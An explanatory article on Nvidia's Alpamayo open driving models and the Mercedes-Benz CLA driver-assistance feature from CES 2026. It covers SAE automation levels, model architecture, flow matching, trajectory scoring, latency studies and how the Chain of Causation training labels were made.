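# Nvidia's Alpamayo driving models and the Mercedes-Benz CLA with Nvidia DRIVE, announced at CES 2026

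## What did Nvidia and Mercedes-Benz announce at CES 2026?

Alpamayo is a family of AI models, simulation tools and datasets for developing self-driving cars. The American chip company Nvidia launched it on 5 January 2026 at CES, the annual technology trade show in Las Vegas, and outside developers can download it. The main model at launch, Alpamayo 1, uses video from a car's cameras to plan a path for about the next six seconds, and generates a short text giving the reason for that path. At the same show, Nvidia and Mercedes-Benz presented the new Mercedes-Benz CLA, the first car with a complete set of Nvidia's driving software.

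Press coverage often treats all this as one product, but there are three:

- Alpamayo, the open models and tools, which researchers and carmakers run on their own computers to develop driving software.
- DRIVE AV, the software that Nvidia supplies to carmakers for cars on the road.
- MB.DRIVE ASSIST PRO, the Mercedes-Benz name for a driver-assistance feature in the CLA. It runs on DRIVE AV and steers, brakes and accelerates in city traffic and on highways, while the driver watches the road the whole time.

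Mixing them up leads to errors. For example, a buyer might judge the CLA by Alpamayo 1's simulator score, which indicates very little about how the car will behave.

### The open models

In its launch press release, Nvidia (2026) listed what developers could download that day. Alpamayo 1 has 10 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, which Nvidia published on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. AlpaSim is a driving simulator with public source code. The Physical AI Open Datasets contain recordings from real roads. According to Nvidia's companion post for researchers, they cover 1,727 hours of driving in 25 countries, split into more than 300,000 20-second clips. Nvidia also offers over 900 reconstructed scenes to run in the simulator, according to the same post.

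Nvidia had already announced the model in December 2025, about a month before CES, at NeurIPS, a large AI research conference. It was then called Alpamayo-R1, as TechFinitive's *Nvidia expands autonomous vehicle offerings with AI models* reported. A copy of the model's documentation, NVIDIA's *Alpamayo R1 10B* (2025), dates the release to 3 December. At CES Nvidia renamed the model Alpamayo 1, but its research paper, *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), keeps the old name. The licence at launch prohibited commercial use, but Nvidia has since lifted that restriction.

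Nvidia's press release listed four organisations as supporters and described them as "showing interest": the carmakers JLR (Jaguar and Land Rover) and Lucid, the ride-hailing company Uber, and the research group Berkeley DeepDrive. Mercedes-Benz was not among them. None of the executives quoted announced a car or a service. Kai Stepper of Lucid called simulation, datasets and reasoning models "important elements of the evolution", and Thomas Müller of JLR praised the decision to open-source the models. Wei Zhan, codirector of Berkeley DeepDrive, was the most specific, expecting the release to let the group train models at a larger scale than before. In *LLM Info* (2026), a fact sheet for AI systems, Nvidia cautions that interest is not the same as confirmed production deployment.

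### The car

Mercedes-Benz said in its CES announcement that the driver can press a button and let the car navigate city streets from the parking lot to the destination. The driver can adjust the steering at any time without switching the system off. Nvidia wrote in a post about the CLA that the software also chooses lanes, makes turns and yields to pedestrians and cyclists, and that it should work "from any address to any address". Nvidia calls the software DRIVE AV throughout the post and never mentions Alpamayo.

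Jensen Huang, Nvidia's founder and chief executive, linked Alpamayo and the CLA more closely on stage. He introduced Alpamayo and then played a video of a hands-free drive, according to Rev's transcript of the keynote, *NVIDIA at CES 2026*. Axios' *ChatGPT moment for physical AI* (2026) reports that the car drove through San Francisco, avoiding pedestrians and taking turns. Huang then described self-driving technology as a stack of layers, with the car at the bottom, followed by chips, computing infrastructure, models and the application. "The model layer in this case is Alpamayo", he said, and the application was the Mercedes-Benz. Nvidia's written recap of the keynote calls the CLA the first passenger car featuring Alpamayo. But the company's press release describes the Alpamayo models as something developers learn from and adapt, "rather than running directly in-vehicle". The two statements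 conflict unless "Alpamayo" in the keynote meant something broader than the models anyone can download.

Huang called the CLA Nvidia's "first entire stack endeavor", meaning that Nvidia had worked on every layer of the stack and would also help operate and maintain the software after the sale. He said Nvidia began working on self-driving cars eight years before the keynote, Mercedes-Benz joined three years later, and the Nvidia team now has several thousand people.

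Huang said the car would be on the road in the United States in the first quarter of 2026 and in Europe in the second, and he thought Asia would follow in the third and fourth. In its post about the CLA, Nvidia expected the assistance feature in the US by the end of the year. The US and European dates have since slipped. Mercedes-Benz now promises the feature in the US and Germany for the first half of 2027, according to its page *MB.DRIVE ASSIST PRO*, last updated in November 2026.

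### Who is driving

Huang called the CLA "the first AV car from NVIDIA", using the abbreviation for autonomous vehicle, but the feature in the CLA is not autonomous on the scale that the industry uses. The scale comes from SAE International, a vehicle engineering standards body, and runs from Level 0 (no automation) to Level 5 (a car that can drive itself anywhere). It grades how the work is divided between the human and the machine, not how well the machine drives.

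MB.DRIVE ASSIST PRO is a Level 2 system. At Level 2 the car continuously controls both steering and speed, but *Levels of Automation*, from the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, summarises the human's role as "you drive, you monitor". PAVE's *Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a handout on the SAE scale, says the person behind the wheel is still driving even with both feet off the pedals and without steering. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) places the main division between Levels 2 and 3, because from Level 3 upwards the system performs the complete driving task, including watching the road and responding to it. At Level 4 the system is fully responsible for driving within a limited service area, such as one city, and needs no human driver there. The usual example is a robotaxi with an empty front seat.

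A car may cross a whole city without the driver touching anything and still be Level 2, because the maker relies on the driver to catch its mistakes. A Level 4 car has nobody to catch them, so its designers have to give much more weight to strange and rare situations.

Automation levels apply to features, not software brands. In *Mercedes-Benz Unveils New S-Class Built on NVIDIA DRIVE AV*, an Nvidia post from later in January 2026, Soares describes DRIVE AV as the basis for both Level 2 assistance and a planned Level 4 version of the S-Class, a larger Mercedes-Benz. Alpamayo's launch material is almost entirely about Level 4, but the CLA feature Nvidia presented alongside it is Level 2.

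### Modular and end-to-end driving

Engineers long built self-driving software as a chain of separate modules. A perception module finds the objects around the car, a prediction module estimates where they will go, and a planning module picks a path between them. Engineers decide by hand what each module passes to the next, such as a list of boxes labeled "car", "cyclist" or "pedestrian", each with a position and a speed. Such a system is fairly easy to check. If the car brakes for no reason, an engineer can look at the list to see whether perception reported an object that wasn't there. But the planner doesn't receive any information that has no place in the list. If a police officer waves traffic through a junction, for example, the planner receives only the position and speed of a "pedestrian".

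End-to-end systems drop the hand-made lists. Developers train one neural network, or several jointly, to go straight from sensor data to the car's motion. They mostly do this by imitation, recording human drivers and training the network to reproduce what the drivers did. The officer's wave now has a chance of affecting the decision, since no one has fixed in advance which details count. But an engineer can no longer read off why the car braked. Imitation also works poorly where there are few examples to imitate, and *Alpamayo-R1* starts from this problem.

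The industry calls those situations the long tail. A few kinds of situation, such as following a car or stopping at a red light, make up nearly all driving time, while a very large number of other kinds almost never happen. More data does not easily solve this. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that there are 10,000 kinds of rare situation and each occurs once every 10 million kilometres. A car would then meet one of them often, about every 1,000 kilometres. Nvidia trained Alpamayo 1 on 80,000 hours of driving, which is about 4 million kilometres if the average speed was 50 km/h. On these assumptions, the recordings would contain, on average, less than one example of each kind.

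### Why a written reason might help

Nvidia has the model put its decision into words. A vision-language model is a neural network that takes in images and text and outputs text. A vision-language-action model, or VLA, also outputs physical actions. In Alpamayo 1, the action is a trajectory of 64 future positions, one for every tenth of a second. The text is a reasoning trace, which gives a driving decision and its cause in a fixed format Nvidia calls the Chain of Causation. *Alpamayo-R1* includes an example from an all-way stop. The model lists the stop sign and the traffic as its reasons for slowing down, identifies a black SUV and a white pickup in the junction as the reason it must yield, and then plans to continue straight.

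Huang argued for this in the keynote on the grounds that nobody can collect an example of everything that might happen on every road in every country, but most rare scenes consist of smaller, ordinary pieces. A model that can break a scene into those pieces and handle them, he said, does not need a previous example of the whole scene.

At launch, Nvidia used the example of a traffic light that has failed at a busy junction. Ali Kani, Nvidia's head of automotive, said Alpamayo 1 handles such cases by "breaking down problems into steps", according to the news site Attack of the Fanboy. Transport Topics' *Nvidia Reveals New AI Tools for Autonomous Vehicles, Robots* (2026) also cites the failed light as the kind of unexpected situation Nvidia had in mind.

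The dark traffic light is a well-chosen example because a network that only imitates drivers has been trained on thousands of junctions with a green light, where drivers go, and thousands with a red one, where they stop, but hardly any with a dark one. Nothing guarantees that it will respond correctly. The scene is much more familiar when broken into steps. When a signal is off, the usual American rule is to treat the junction as an all-way stop. The car should therefore stop, let the vehicles that came earlier go first, check the crossing for pedestrians, and move off when its turn comes. Recordings of junctions with stop signs are plentiful, and the model handles one in the trace about the SUV and the pickup.

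It is less clear how well this works in other rare cases. Huang said it was "very likely" that unusual scenes break down into ordinary ones, but he gave no measurement. Some surely do not. A flooded underpass can look much like a wet road, and nothing familiar in the picture shows how deep the water is. Reasoning also cannot make up for something the model failed to notice. *Alpamayo-R1* gives an example from an earlier stage of training, in which the model overlooked the barriers of a construction site and described the scene as normal driving. A dark traffic light may be just as easy to miss because it gives no signal.

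The argument also needs the path to follow from the text. A network can produce a sensible sentence about yielding alongside a trajectory that does not yield. To address this, Nvidia's researchers added a reward in training for paths that match the stated manoeuvre. They list other benefits of written reasons: people can read them, a separate safety system might check them while the car is moving, and trainers can grade them as well as the path.

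### Teacher and student models

Alpamayo 1 is large for an in-car model. According to its documentation, it needs a graphics processor with at least 24 gigabytes of memory, and Nvidia tested it on the H100, a data-centre chip. Nvidia therefore presents it as a teacher for smaller models, through a technique called distillation. A developer runs the large model on many driving clips, stores its outputs, and trains a smaller model, the student, to produce the same outputs from the same clips. In a variant, the student also learns to match the teacher's internal signals. The student needs less computing power and runs faster, and a carmaker can adapt it to its own cameras and computer.

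A student model never copies its teacher perfectly, so a developer has to test the student separately. The student can also be built without some of the teacher's abilities. For example, a carmaker could distil only the driving paths, and the model in the car would then output no reasons for its decisions.

When Nvidia says the models do not run in vehicles, it is describing how it intends developers to use them. The statement does not rule out running them in a vehicle. *Alpamayo-R1* reports road tests in which the model drove a test vehicle in a city and took 99 milliseconds to produce each plan.

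### How researchers score a planned path

The cheapest way to test a driving model is to give it a recording. The model receives a few moments of video from a real trip and plans a path, and the tester compares the path with what the human driver did next. Researchers call this an open-loop test, because the plan has no effect on anything. The usual score is the average displacement error, or ADE. The tester measures the distance between the planned and the recorded position at each moment and takes the mean:

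ADE = (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ) / n

Here n is the number of positions, and each d is a distance in metres. In this example, a driver brakes for a stop line 20 metres ahead, and two plans cover the same four seconds. The positions below are in metres forward and metres to the left.

| Time | Human driver | Plan A | Error of A | Plan B | Error of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | (8, 0) | (8, 0) | 0 m | (8, 0) | 0 m |
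| 2 s | (14, 0) | (15, 0) | 1 m | (14.3, 0.4) | 0.5 m |
| 3 s | (18, 0) | (21, 0) | 3 m | (18.6, 0.8) | 1 m |
| 4 s | (20, 0) | (26, 0) | 6 m | (20.9, 1.2) | 1.5 m |

Plan A brakes too late and ends six metres past the line. Its ADE is (0 + 1 + 3 + 6) / 4 = 2.5 metres. Plan B brakes almost correctly but drifts left, and its ADE is (0 + 0.5 + 1 + 1.5) / 4 = 0.75 metres.

Models like Alpamayo 1 can produce several different plans for one scene, and researchers often report minADE, the score of the best one. If A and B came from the same model, its minADE would be 0.75 metres. Nvidia's researchers use six plans per scene. Scoring several plans makes sense because a driver at a junction might sensibly turn or go straight on, and a single plan would score badly whenever the human chose the other option. But a car can follow only one plan, and minADE does not measure whether the model would have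 picked A or B.

Both scores have a more basic fault because they measure only how close a plan is to the path one human drove. Plan B's 1.2-metre drift counts the same whether the space to the left is empty or occupied by a parked truck. A plan that passes an obstacle safely on the right scores badly if the human passed it on the left.

Mistakes also can't build up in an open-loop test. Suppose a model steers five centimetres too far to the right with every new plan. In a recording, the next frame still shows the road from the human driver's position in the middle of the lane, so the error stays at five centimetres. On a real road, the car would be a metre off after twenty plans, and its cameras would show a view unlike anything in the recordings of careful drivers. Nvidia cites this compounding of small errors as a reason to train and test models in closed loop.

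In a closed-loop test, the simulator moves the car along the first part of the model's plan, works out what the cameras would show from the new position, passes those images to the model, and repeats. The tester can then count events such as the car leaving the road or coming too close to someone. *Alpamayo-R1* cites research that found that good open-loop scores do not reliably lead to good closed-loop driving.

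Closed-loop tests differ in how much of the simulated world reacts to the driving model. In Nvidia's example of a lane change, a replay may keep the car in the next lane on its recorded path whatever the model does, whereas a simulator with reactive traffic can have that car slow down or make room. In the closed-loop tests in *Alpamayo-R1*, the model's errors affected its later inputs, but the other vehicles and the pedestrians kept to their recorded paths.

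## How does Alpamayo turn camera images into a reason and a path?

In closed loop, a driving model must replan each time the car moves a little. At each planning step in Alpamayo 1, a vision encoder first converts the camera images into tokens, the units of data that a language model works with. A large network, the backbone, uses these tokens and the car's recent motion to generate the reasoning trace. A smaller network, the action expert, then produces the trajectory from the backbone's stored calculations.

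*Alpamayo-R1* describes this design but mostly leaves out how the released model runs in practice. In *Latency Analysis and Optimization of Alpamayo 1 via Efficient Trajectory Generation*, Jeon, Lee and colleagues (2026) worked that out from Nvidia's 3,462 lines of published code. The released model takes four images, a tenth of a second apart, from each of four cameras (front, front zoom, left and right). Most of the experiments in Nvidia's paper used only two front cameras. The software also turns the recent motion, recorded as 16 positions and headings from the last 1.6 seconds, into tokens. A short fixed instruction tells the model to output its reasoning before the trajectory.

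The backbone holds most of the model's parameters. Roh, Kim and Kim (2026), in *OOM-Free Alpamayo via CPU-GPU Memory Swapping for Vision-Language-Action Models*, counted about 0.6 billion parameters in the vision encoder, 8.2 billion in the backbone with its text output layer, and 2.3 billion in the action expert. The total is about 11 billion, slightly more than the "10B" in the model's name.

### From images to tokens

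The vision encoder divides each image into squares of 14 by 14 pixels, so an image 448 pixels wide and 280 high becomes a grid of 32 by 20 squares. The encoder then halves the grid in both directions, which leaves 16 by 10, or 160 tokens. Each token is a long list of numbers describing an area of 28 by 28 pixels.

At that image size, the released model's 16 images come to 2,560 tokens. The cars that recorded Nvidia's training data have seven cameras, and four images from each would come to 4,480 tokens. The backbone has to process all the tokens before generating the first word of a reason, so each added camera delays the plan.

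*Alpamayo-R1* therefore supports two more compact encoders. The first combines all the camera images into a triplane, a set of three flat grids that show the space around the car from above, from the side and from the front. In the paper's example, the space is 96 cells long, 96 wide and 48 high, and each token covers 8 by 8 cells of one grid. The view from above needs 12 × 12 = 144 tokens and the other two need 12 × 6 = 72 each, so one moment takes 288 tokens however many cameras the car has. Encoding seven cameras separately would take 1,120.

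A triplane still encodes each moment separately, although little changes in a tenth of a second. The other encoder, Flex, condenses the tokens from all cameras and moments together into a fixed number that the developer chooses. In Nvidia's test with four cameras, Flex used 8 tokens per image instead of the default encoder's 160, and its minADE was still 2% lower. The triplane version with 45 tokens per image was 4% worse than the default.

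These results suggest that most of the 160 tokens are redundant for planning an ordinary path. They are weaker evidence about rare situations, because losing a small object in compression would hardly affect an average over many drives. Nvidia kept the one-image-at-a-time encoder as the default because it suits a car with few cameras and a short video history. The paper recommends triplanes for more cameras and Flex for more cameras with a long history.

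### Generating the reason

The backbone is Cosmos-Reason, a vision-language model that Nvidia trained to answer questions about the physical world. The released version may differ slightly from the network in the paper. Jeon and colleagues found that its code builds on Qwen3-VL, an open vision-language model, while the first Cosmos-Reason used the older Qwen2.5-VL.

The backbone works in two phases. In the first, called prefilling, it processes all the input tokens in parallel. At each of its 36 layers, it computes two lists of numbers per token, a key and a value, and stores them in a memory called the KV cache. The key works like a label that later tokens can match against, and the value is the information they get from a match.

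In the second phase, decoding, the backbone generates the reason one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each new token, it uses the keys and values of everything before it to compute a probability for every possible next token, then picks one at random according to those probabilities. The same scene can therefore produce different reasons on different runs. Each new token adds its keys and values to the cache.

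The code allows up to 256 tokens for a reason, but every reason Jeon and colleagues got had between 11 and 20. So most reasons from the released model are one short sentence, far shorter than the stop-sign example in Nvidia's paper.

### Why the model predicts acceleration and curvature

The action expert predicts an acceleration and a curvature for each tenth of a second, 128 numbers in all, and a fixed formula converts them into the trajectory's 64 future positions. Curvature measures how sharply the path bends and equals one divided by the radius of the turn.

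Nvidia's researchers first tried training on positions but found that sensor noise interfered. Suppose a car drives at a steady speed and one recorded position is 5 centimetres too far forward. The car then appears to go 0.5 m/s too fast for a tenth of a second and 0.5 m/s too slow for the next. That change would take a deceleration of 10 m/s², which is an emergency stop. A network that learns to reproduce such positions also learns the jitter. The researchers instead fit a smooth series of accelerations and curvatures to each recorded drive, and the network learns to predict that series.

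The conversion formula treats the car as a unicycle, a single wheel that rolls where it points and cannot slide sideways. With speed v, heading θ, position (x, y), acceleration a, curvature κ and a time step Δt of 0.1 seconds, the next values are:

v′ = v + a·Δt

θ′ = θ + κ·v·Δt + ½·κ·a·Δt²

x′ = x + ½·Δt·(v·cos θ + v′·cos θ′)

y′ = y + ½·Δt·(v·sin θ + v′·sin θ′)

For example, a car at position (0, 0) might be heading straight ahead at 10 m/s (36 km/h). The action expert predicts gentle braking (−2 m/s²) and a left bend with a 50-metre radius, which is a curvature of κ = 0.02 per metre.

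- Speed: 10 + (−2 × 0.1) = 9.8 m/s.
- Heading: 0 + (0.02 × 10 × 0.1) + (½ × 0.02 × −2 × 0.01) = 0.0198 radians, or about 1.1 degrees to the left.
- Forward position: ½ × 0.1 × (10 × 1 + 9.8 × 0.9998) = 0.99 metres.
- Sideways position: ½ × 0.1 × (10 × 0 + 9.8 × 0.0198) = 0.0097 metres, or about 1 centimetre to the left.

The software repeats this 64 times, starting each step from the result of the last, and gets a path 6.4 seconds long. The path can't contain a sideways jump, because no acceleration or curvature would produce one. But the equations don't limit how hard the car brakes or how tightly it turns, so the action expert still has to learn what is safe and comfortable.

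### From random numbers to a path

The action expert produces all 128 numbers together using a method called flow matching. It starts from random numbers and corrects them in several small steps until they form a sensible series of accelerations and curvatures.

To train it, the researchers take the series A from a real drive and a random series ε of the same length, and mix them:

A(t) = t·A + (1 − t)·ε

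The mixture moves in a straight line from pure noise at t = 0 to the human driver's series at t = 1, in the direction A − ε. The action expert receives the mixture, the value of t and the backbone's cache, and training adjusts it to predict that direction.

On the road there is no recorded answer, so the expert starts from noise and follows its own predictions v. Each small move is called an Euler step:

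A(t + δ) = A(t) + δ·v(A(t), observations, reason)

The default δ is 0.1, so there are ten steps. Suppose one of the 128 numbers starts at +1 and the right acceleration is −2. The direction is −2 − 1 = −3, each step adds 0.1 × −3 = −0.3, and after ten steps the number reaches −2. Real predictions are less exact, and the direction can change between steps.

The random start is useful because a scene often allows more than one good path. If a truck blocks the lane, a car might pass it on the left or on the right, and a network that averaged the two paths would aim at the truck. With flow matching, some random starts lead to the left-hand path and others to the right-hand one. In *FlashDrive*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2026) found that the directions changed sharply from step to step at the beginning and end, but hardly at all in the middle. Their explanation is that the early steps settle the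 rough shape, such as the lane or the direction of a turn, and the last steps fit the path to the road.

Flow matching is faster than generating the path as the backbone generates text, with one token per acceleration or curvature value. *Alpamayo-R1* reports that a path takes 8.75 milliseconds with five steps of flow matching, compared with 222 milliseconds for 127 tokens. Nvidia still uses these tokens in training so that the backbone can learn reasons and paths in the same format.

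The paper also compares the quality of the paths, but with a different token-based model, which compresses a whole path into six tokens. Flow matching was only 1.16 times as fast as this model, but 97% of its paths kept acceleration within a comfortable range, against 44% for the six-token model. In the simulator, the flow-matching model drove an average of 1.27 km between incidents that were its fault, against 0.59 km for the six-token model. The large gains in speed and comfort therefore come from different comparisons, and the paper does not report how comfortable the 127-token paths were.

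### How long one plan takes

Nvidia's researchers say that driving in real time usually requires producing each plan within 100 milliseconds. They measured 3.43 milliseconds for the vision encoder, 16.54 for prefilling, 70 for a 40-token reason and 8.75 for the path, for a total of about 99. Without the reason, a plan would take about 29 milliseconds.

Each token of the reason takes 1.75 milliseconds, so a 41st token would push the total over 100 milliseconds. The measurement used five flow-matching steps, and the default ten would bring the total to about 107 milliseconds.

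The researchers made this measurement on an RTX 6000 Pro Blackwell, a graphics card for workstations. Li and colleagues timed the released models on the same type of card and got very different results. Alpamayo 1 took 704 milliseconds per plan, and Alpamayo 1.5, its March 2026 successor, took 717. Alpamayo 1.5 also accepts navigation instructions and varying numbers of cameras, according to NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-1.5-10B* (2026). The last column below gives the time for Alpamayo 1.5 after Li and colleagues sped it up.

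| Stage | *Alpamayo-R1* | Alpamayo 1.5, Li and colleagues | Alpamayo 1.5, sped up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision encoder | 3.43 ms | 87.0 ms | 12.0 ms |
| Prefilling | 16.54 ms | 165.3 ms | 47.2 ms |
| Reason | 70 ms | 271.7 ms | 45.3 ms |
| Path | 8.75 ms | 192.9 ms | 46.9 ms |
| Total | 99 ms | 717 ms | 151 ms |

More camera images and less optimized software could explain part of the gap, but probably not all of it. The released model needed about 18 milliseconds per token of text, ten times as long as in Nvidia's measurement, and about 3 milliseconds even after every speed-up. *Alpamayo-R1* does not give the size of the model it timed, and many of its experiments used versions with only 0.5 billion parameters. Nvidia may well have measured the 99 milliseconds on a much smaller model than the one it released.

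At 50 km/h, a car travels 1.4 metres in 99 milliseconds and 10 metres in 717.

### Running the model on smaller hardware

Li and colleagues cut the time to 151 milliseconds mainly by removing repeated work. Three of the four images from each camera were already used for the previous plan, so their version reuses the stored results and encodes only the newest image. A small helper model predicts several tokens of the reason at once and the backbone checks them together, which works because the reasons are short and formulaic. Four of the eight flow-matching steps reuse the direction from the step before. Finally, the researchers quantized the backbone, which means they stored its parameters less precisely, with 4 bits each instead of 16. They left the action expert at 16 bits because its output is more sensitive to rounding.

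The faster model lost little accuracy. With six plans per scene, minADE rose from 0.77 to 0.84 metres, while the error of a single plan fell from 1.71 to 1.57 metres. In 100 simulated scenes, the share with a collision fell from 19% to 15%, but a score for driving in the wrong direction got worse. The difference in collisions is too small to conclude that the faster model is safer.

On a Jetson Thor, a compact Nvidia computer for robots, the same changes cut the time from 3.8 seconds to 0.94. At 50 km/h, a car would still travel 13 metres between plans.

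Jeon and colleagues found another source of delay on a DGX Spark, a small desktop machine. One plan took about 4 seconds and six took 13.3, because the released code generates a separate reason for every path. They changed the code to generate one reason and start six paths from it with different random numbers. After they also sped up the action expert somewhat, six plans took 4.1 seconds. The paths stayed about as varied as before, and minADE rose only from 0.725 to 0.743 metres.

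Memory is the other obstacle, because Alpamayo 1 needs about 21.5 gigabytes and many consumer graphics cards have 12 to 16. Roh and colleagues kept part of the model in the computer's main memory and loaded each layer onto the card just before it was needed. This leaves the model unchanged, so it doesn't reduce accuracy, but producing a plan on a 16-gigabyte card still took about 4 seconds.

Pruning shrinks the model by deleting the parts that contribute least. Kim, Son and colleagues (2026), in *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs*, removed 39% of Alpamayo 1.5's parameters without retraining it. Peak memory fell by 37%, and planning time fell from 1,342 to 978 milliseconds on their hardware. The average error of the model's closest predicted path (minADE) rose from 0.84 to 0.95 metres. The pruned model scored slightly higher than the original in the simulator, but this is weak evidence of better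 driving because the simulator measures progress along the human driver's route, and the original lost points in some scenes for choosing a different but acceptable route.

None of this work gets the released 10-billion-parameter models below 100 milliseconds, even on a workstation card. For cars, NVIDIA points developers to distilled models that run on its DRIVE AGX Thor computer. It has also released a small model, Alpamayo 2 Edge, which has 2.65 billion parameters and is likewise divided into a backbone and an action expert. Kim and colleagues measured its minADE at 0.92 metres on 500 test recordings, compared with 0.84 for Alpamayo 1.5. On 262 unusual scenes, the small model did slightly better, with 0.96 compared with 1.00.

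### Why the path need not follow the reason

The action expert has access to the whole KV cache, which includes the keys and values of the camera images, the recent motion and the instruction, as well as those of the reason the backbone has generated. It is therefore not limited to carrying out the reason.

The reason takes up very little of the cache. Jeon and colleagues put the cache at 454 megabytes with a 20-token reason, and the action expert's 64 time steps add 9.44 megabytes. If every token and time step takes up the same space, the cache holds about 3,080 tokens, less than 1% of them from the reason. That share does not measure the reason's influence, since a single word such as "yield" could matter more than hundreds of image tokens showing empty road.

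The expert needs the images because a sentence about yielding to a pedestrian does not specify how far away the pedestrian is or where the kerb runs. But the expert can also work out a path from the images alone, without using the sentence. The architecture therefore allows the model to give a reason for stopping alongside a path that keeps the car moving.

Kim and colleagues found signs that generating text and planning a path are partly separate inside the backbone. In its later layers, the parts that matter most for the text are often not the ones that matter most for the path. When the researchers removed 24% of the model and kept only what mattered for the path, its accuracy on a set of questions about driving videos fell from 73% to 37%, about the same as always answering "yes" (38%). Its score in the simulator did not fall. When they kept only what mattered for the text, the path error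 almost doubled. The experiment does not prove that the path is independent of the reason, because answering questions is not the same as giving a reason for a manoeuvre.

The backbone finishes the reason before the action expert starts on the path, so the text can't be a description of a path that already exists. Whether the path matches the reason still depends on training.

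## How was the model trained to give reasons?

A recording of a drive contains video and the car's movements, but not the driver's reasons. To train Alpamayo to give reasons, Nvidia needed a large set of clips with a written reason for each decision. Other research groups had already published such explanations, but *Alpamayo-R1* describes three faults in them.

Many explanations are vague about what the car does. One published example ends with "Please be cautious", which could mean braking, steering around someone or driving on. Some list details that don't affect the decision, such as sunny weather or a wide road. Others give causes that appear only after the decision, because the writer had watched the whole clip. For example, a driver who brakes 10 seconds into a clip can't be reacting to a cyclist who appears at 13 seconds. Training on such an explanation teaches a network to mention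 things that are not in its images.

Nvidia's Chain of Causation (CoC) format has a rule against each fault:

- The trace must state a decision from a closed list of 15. Seven are about speed, such as yielding or following the car ahead, and eight are about position, such as turning or changing lanes. A trace can have at most one of each kind.
- Every cause must be visible in the two seconds before the keyframe, which is usually the moment just before the driver acts.
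- The trace includes only causes that influenced the decision.

The list of possible causes is open-ended, because a rare situation may involve something nobody anticipated. The decisions have exact definitions that separate similar manoeuvres. For example, braking behind a slower car in the same lane counts as following, while braking to let a car cross counts as yielding.

### One clip, step by step

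Suppose a car drives down a city street on a sunny day. Nine seconds into the 20-second clip, a pedestrian steps onto a crosswalk. The driver starts braking at 10 seconds, and at 13 seconds a cyclist comes out from behind a parked van. A free-form explanation might be "It is sunny, and the driver should watch out for the pedestrian and the cyclist", which has all three faults. Nvidia's procedure would handle the clip as follows:

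1. **Clip selection.** Software searches the recordings for 16 kinds of scenario. In 11 of them the driver reacts to something, and this clip matches one of those, yielding to a pedestrian or cyclist. In the other five the driver watches or prepares, for example while waiting for a gap to change lanes.
2. **Keyframe.** The keyframe is half a second before the driver starts braking, at 9.5 seconds.
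3. **Causes.** The labeller looks at the video from 7.5 to 9.5 seconds and notes the pedestrian stepping onto the crosswalk. The weather and the van don't matter to the decision, and the cyclist has not appeared yet.
4. **Decision.** The labeller watches the next six seconds and picks the first decision after the keyframe, which is to yield. The car stays in its lane, so there is no new decision about position.
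5. **Trace.** The labeller combines the two: "Yield to the pedestrian stepping onto the crosswalk."

If several causes are possible, the labeller prefers the most immediate one. For a car waiting third in line at a red light, that is the stopped car in front, not the light.

Even with the two-second window, a label can still mention something that isn't in the model's images, because the released 10-billion-parameter models receive images from only about the last 0.4 seconds. If a child walks behind the van one second before the keyframe, the label may mention the child even though none of those images show the child. The window also excludes some real causes, such as a roadworks sign the car passed five seconds earlier.

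### Labels from people and from GPT-5

The paper's CoC dataset has 700,000 video segments. Vision-language models such as OpenAI's GPT-5 labelled most of them, and people verified about 10%.

The human annotators used a tool that separates the two seconds before the keyframe from the six seconds after it. They also discarded clips of illegal or unsafe driving, so that the model would not learn to justify it. A second annotator checked every label, and experienced auditors also checked 10% to 20% of them.

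For the automatic labels, software first assigned each drive ten meta-actions per second, which are basic movements such as "gentle decelerate" or "steer left". A left lane change, for instance, might consist of steering left, steering briefly right and then going straight. Moments when the meta-action changed became keyframes. GPT-5 then received the video at two frames per second, with the car's path and meta-actions, and wrote the causes, the decision and the trace.

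GPT-5 needed the video from after the keyframe to identify the decision. The prompt limited causes to the first two seconds, but GPT-5 may not always have followed that instruction, so some automatic labels may still include causes from after the keyframe.

Nvidia's researchers also used GPT-5 to check the labels on 2,000 samples. They gave it true-or-false questions about the decision, the causes and whether the causes explained the decision, because asking for an overall grade might have produced unreliable answers. GPT-5's answers matched those of human evaluators 92% of the time. On this test, CoC traces had a causal score 132.8% higher than free-form traces.

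The paper doesn't give the two scores behind that percentage. If the maximum is 100%, the free-form traces scored at most 43%, because a higher score could not have risen by 132.8%. The difference is large, but some of it comes from the choice of questions, which are about explicit decisions and their causes. The CoC format requires both, while free-form explanations often leave them out.

Neither GPT-5 nor the annotators could ask the drivers why they acted, so each label is an observer's best explanation of what a human driver did. The model learns to produce explanations of that kind. The labels contain no information about how the network chooses a path, so even a model that imitated them perfectly could still give reasons that don't match how it chose its path.

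### The driving data

The reasons are a small addition to a large collection of ordinary driving recordings. Nvidia trained the models in the paper on 80,000 hours of its own recordings from more than 1,700 cities in 25 countries, and tested them in areas it had left out of training. This collection is private and much larger than the datasets Nvidia has published. Nvidia says it trained Alpamayo 1 and 1.5 on the same number of hours but with 3 million reasoning traces, over four times as many as the paper describes. For Alpamayo 2 Super, a 34-billion-parameter model that Nvidia released in August 2026, the figures are about 115,000 hours and 3.7 million traces.

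The researchers tested how much the amount of driving data matters by training a small model, with 0.5 billion parameters, on different numbers of video segments. Its best minADE was 1.016 metres with 100,000 segments, 0.880 metres with 500,000 and 0.874 metres with 2 million. Quadrupling the data from 500,000 segments improved the score by less than 1%. A larger model might have gained more, as might a longer training run, since the researchers kept the number of training steps fixed. The average could also hide an improvement in rare situations.

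### Learning paths, then reasons

Nvidia had already trained the backbone, Cosmos-Reason, on 3.7 million questions and answers about the physical world. For Alpamayo, the researchers added 100,000 driving samples that identify the important objects in a scene and give reasons for the car's next action.

The researchers then trained the backbone to produce paths. They rounded every acceleration and curvature in a recorded drive to one of a fixed set of values, each with its own token, and the backbone learned to predict these tokens the way a language model learns to predict words. They trained the action expert on the same drives through flow matching, without letting this training change the backbone.

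In the next stage, supervised fine-tuning, the model trained on the CoC dataset. Each example contained the camera images, the car's recent motion, the correct trace and the human driver's path. Training minimised this loss:

L = −log p(reason, path | images, motion)

Here p is the probability that the model gives to the recorded reason and path. The loss is the sum of one term per token. If the model gives the correct next token a probability of 0.5, that token adds 0.69 to the loss, and at 0.9 it adds 0.11.

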